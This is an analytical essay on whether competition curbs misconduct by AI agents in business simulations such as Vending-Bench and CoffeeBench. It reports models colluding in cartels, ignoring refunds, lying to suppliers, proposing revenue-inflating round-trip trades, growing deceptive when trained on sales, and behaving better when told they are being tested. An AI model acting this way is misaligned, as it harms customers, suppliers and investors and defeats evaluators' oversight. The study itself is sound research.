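Breaking a promise can also help customers, because a truce between rivals usually meant keeping prices up. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. An agent that always kept its word would be a more reliable cartel member, so honesty towards rivals protects customers only if the agent also refuses to collude. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both refused to collude, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times.

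If conduct has little effect on profit, selection will neither remove misconduct nor spread it quickly. Firms will choose models for other reasons, such as running cost, and their customers and suppliers will get whatever conduct comes with the model. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, averaged $14,428 alone and cost $104 a year to run. Astra cost $810 a year but was still about $380 ahead after running costs. If profits shrank in proportion to sales while running costs stayed the same, though, a business less than about two-thirds as large would have earned more with GPT-6 Sol.

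### Customers who hold no grudges

The Vending-Bench results would be stronger evidence about competition if mistreated customers could take their business elsewhere. Andon Labs describes sales as depending on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, and doesn't mention how the agent has treated its customers. Buyers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, but nothing in the published rules suggests that they avoid a machine whose owner refused them a refund.

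In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing costs, and that there was no clear penalty. Agents could report rivals to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody acted on the reports. Suppliers also appear to have little power, since the published rules describe no way for them to share information or check an agent's claims about other quotes.

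Vending-Bench therefore tests whether agents resist temptation, but hardly tests whether a market would punish those that give in. Its customers never find out about misconduct, so in Klein and Leffler's terms, no premium for good quality would be large enough to make honesty profitable. It is mildly encouraging that honest agents kept up with dishonest ones even though honesty went unrewarded.

The simulation would test market discipline if it were changed slightly so that customers who were refused a refund could switch to the next machine for the rest of the year. If a regular customer buys two items a week and the agent makes $1 on each, that customer is worth $104 a year. Refusing a $2.50 refund at the start of the year would then lose money if more than about one in forty of the refused customers left. Researchers could see whether agents such as Opus 5 learn to pay refunds or are selected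 against, losing their customers to agents that already pay them.

Unlike the simulated customers, other agents do respond to misconduct. Li and colleagues found that an agent's odds of sending a dishonest email were 65 per cent higher if the recipient had recently sent it one. The increase was still 42 per cent when they compared each agent only with itself, so the pattern doesn't arise only because dishonest agents deal with one another. Such retaliation is a poor substitute for customers leaving, because it adds to the misconduct.

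### Agents that recognise the test

Some agents' reasoning describes their customers as simulated. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The model's output also described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but the model proposed it later in the same game. In such cases, a model may behave worse in the simulation than it would in a real shop.

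Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better behaved. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it considered what punishment the simulation might contain. A later model, Fable 5.2, recalled the research paper about the test. 新智元 reports that it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, paid about 40 per cent more than it needed to for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thought its caution explained only part of that result.

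In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task unrelated to business, with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work tentative. But if the effect is general, a customer or regulator can't assume that a model that behaves well in Vending-Bench will also behave well in a real shop.

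### When cheating takes two

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. Every firm could choose its trading partners, so a buyer let down by one farm could go to the other. Some misconduct in this market requires a partner, whereas a vending machine agent can refuse a refund on its own.

The researchers first had eight models take turns running one of the roasters, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as the roaster, averaging $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra at $14,369. Each model had three attempts, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

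They then gave both roasters a revenue target. Astra, which had never lied in Vending-Bench, now proposed that the two rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. If one roaster sells the other $100 of coffee for $300 and buys it back for $300, each records $300 of revenue and neither has earned anything. These figures would mislead anyone who relied on them, such as an investor or a lender. Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

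A model's good record in one business therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct in another, because the owner's targets also matter. The result shows a benefit of having different models in a market, since Astra couldn't carry out the scheme when its rival ran on Sonnet 5.5. But this protection weakens when there are many possible partners. If half of all firms would refuse and a dishonest firm asks five firms at random, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent.

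### Training on what sells

The models in these simulations didn't change in response to their profits. A real firm might retrain its AI on whatever had brought in the most sales, and competition could then change how the AI behaves. Batu El and James Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by having language models compete to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then training them on the versions that simulated audiences preferred.

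| Task | Competitive gain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election messages | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stick to the truth. Audiences rewarded deception only indirectly, by preferring more appealing messages, and making things up is one way to make a message more appealing.

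These are relative increases, so if ten pitches in a hundred were deceptive before training, a 14 per cent rise would make it about eleven. El and Zou also used small models, and another language model played the audience. More importantly, the audience judged each message once and never used the product, so it couldn't discover false claims, complain or warn anybody. The experiment is good evidence that training a model on sales can teach it to deceive where customers can't check what they hear, as with much financial advice. It doesn't show what would happen if the training also counted returned goods and lost customers.

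A firm could include those costs by training its AI on customers' purchases over the following year, not just on the first sale. That would be slow, and a competitor that trained on first sales every week might win most of the customers in the meantime.

### Would the next firm be any different?

Customers who leave a dishonest firm benefit only if another firm is better. Suppose ten firms have 1,000 customers each, five of them refuse refunds, and each of those five loses 200 customers a year, all of whom go to the other five. Each dishonest firm's sales fall by a fifth, and its managers notice. Even if they do nothing, a growing share of customers has an honest supplier.

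Now suppose all ten firms refuse refunds. Each still loses 200 customers, but it gains 200 who have left the other nine. No firm's revenue falls, so no manager has a reason to change anything, and there is no better firm for selection to favour. Hirschman described this problem of customers circulating among equally bad firms. He thought they might do better with less competition, because customers with nowhere else to go would complain to the firm instead of continuing to look for a better one that doesn't exist. If buying agents made switching effortless, customers might circulate faster without being treated any better.

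Shared AI models make this more likely. In a simple illustration, let p be the share of firms that mistreat customers, and suppose a firm's model entirely determines its conduct. Let c be the chance that a customer's next firm runs on the same model as the last one. Otherwise, the next firm is a random draw from the market. The chance that a customer who leaves a bad firm ends up at another bad one is then

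c + (1 − c)p.

If one firm in five mistreats customers, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the next firm uses the same model | Chance that it also mistreats the customer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 92% |

The same number of firms misbehave in every row, so a regulator who only counted complaints might see no difference between these markets. But leaving a firm helps four out of five customers in the first row and fewer than one in ten in the last.

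### Shared models and shared mistakes

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* models a related problem, in which firms that are hiring rank the same applicants using either their own judgement or a shared algorithm. The algorithm may be more accurate than any one firm's judgement, so each firm gains by adopting it. Yet the firms can end up with worse employees overall than if they had all used their own judgement. A second firm judging for itself may spot a good applicant whom the first one missed, but if both use the algorithm, the second repeats the first's mistake.

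The same reasoning applies to customers with a valid complaint. Suppose staff at two shops each wrongly reject 20 per cent of such complaints, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a customer has a valid complaint rejected at one shop, switches, and then has another rejected at the second is 4 per cent. If both shops adopt an AI that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of valid complaints, but always the same kinds, that chance could rise to 10 per cent. Each shop makes fewer mistakes, but switching no longer helps the customers it treats unfairly.

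Choosing a firm that runs on a different model may help less than it seems. Elliot Kim and co-authors compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, chance alone would make them match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. As firms move to the best models, their mistakes could become more alike.

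But Kim's results concern wrong answers on tests, so they apply most directly to honest mistakes, such as misjudging who deserves a refund, and much less to deliberate misconduct. Two models can share a false belief about chemistry and still treat a customer's complaint differently.

### How much conduct differs between models

Models have differed a great deal in how much they misbehave. In the emails that Li and colleagues studied, the share of a model's emails that contained misconduct ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent. Some models sent only a few dozen emails, which makes the extremes unreliable, but models also differed clearly in the Arena games and CoffeeBench.

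Customers who wanted to avoid misconduct would learn little from the developer's name. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models had average misconduct rates of 15.2, 11.2 and 11.9 per cent, but versions from the same developer varied by about 10 percentage points around their average. With only three to five versions per developer, the differences between these averages could easily be due to chance. Customers would need to know which exact version runs a firm, and they usually have no way to find out.

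Firms with the same version can also differ, because owners write their own instructions. TechRepublic describes research in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. Even if all firms rented the same AI, an honest owner could make a firm behave better than its rivals, and a dishonest owner could make one behave worse. These differences lower the effective value of c in the formula above, but only very slightly if most owners write something close to "maximise profit", as Andon Labs did.

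A newcomer's conduct may also depend on the market it enters. Li and colleagues found that agents were more likely to send dishonest emails after receiving them, and newcomers in Cahyono's study often picked up rule-breaking from an experienced partner. A good model that replaces one bad firm among many might not stay good. But misconduct in Li and colleagues' simulation became less common as the simulated year went on, even within the same agent, so agents don't inevitably make one another worse.

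### One correction for every firm

One large advantage of shared models over human managers is that a developer can correct many firms at once. In Foster's study of American retailing, productivity rose as new stores replaced old ones, one at a time. If 10,000 firms rented a model that refused valid refunds, its developer could change all of them with a single update. Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game it played in July, but Opus 5.5 never took part in a cartel when Andon Labs tested it two months later.

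Updates can also spread misconduct. Andon Labs had cited OpenAI's models as an example of how to score well without cheating, until GPT-6 Sol began lying to suppliers. Anthropic's Fable 5 brought back deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. When one human-run firm starts to misbehave, its customers can go to competitors whose conduct hasn't changed. If the same update reaches most firms in a market in the same week, customers may find no firm that still behaves as it did before.

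The developer also needs a reason to make the correction. Its customers are the firms, and some of them profit when their AI lies to a supplier. Opus 5.5 colluded less than Opus 5 and earned less, $9,235 on average compared with $11,182. Nobody has shown that better conduct caused the lower earnings, but an owner who looked only at the balance might keep the older model or move to a competitor's. A developer that corrects its model could lose business to one that doesn't, the same pressure that honest firms face in Shleifer's argument.

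Customers could push in the other direction if firms had to disclose which model and version they ran. A shopper's agent could then treat a bad experience with one firm as a warning about every firm on the same version. This would lower c, because the agent would look for a firm on a different version. The developer would also lose sales when its clients did. In the July Arena games, by contrast, agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

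Courts and regulators might find a shared model easier to deal with than thousands of separate offenders. If the same fault cost 1,000 customers at each of 10,000 firms $5, no customer would sue over it, and each firm would have caused only $5,000 of harm. The total would be $50 million, and one investigation of the model could establish what went wrong at every firm.
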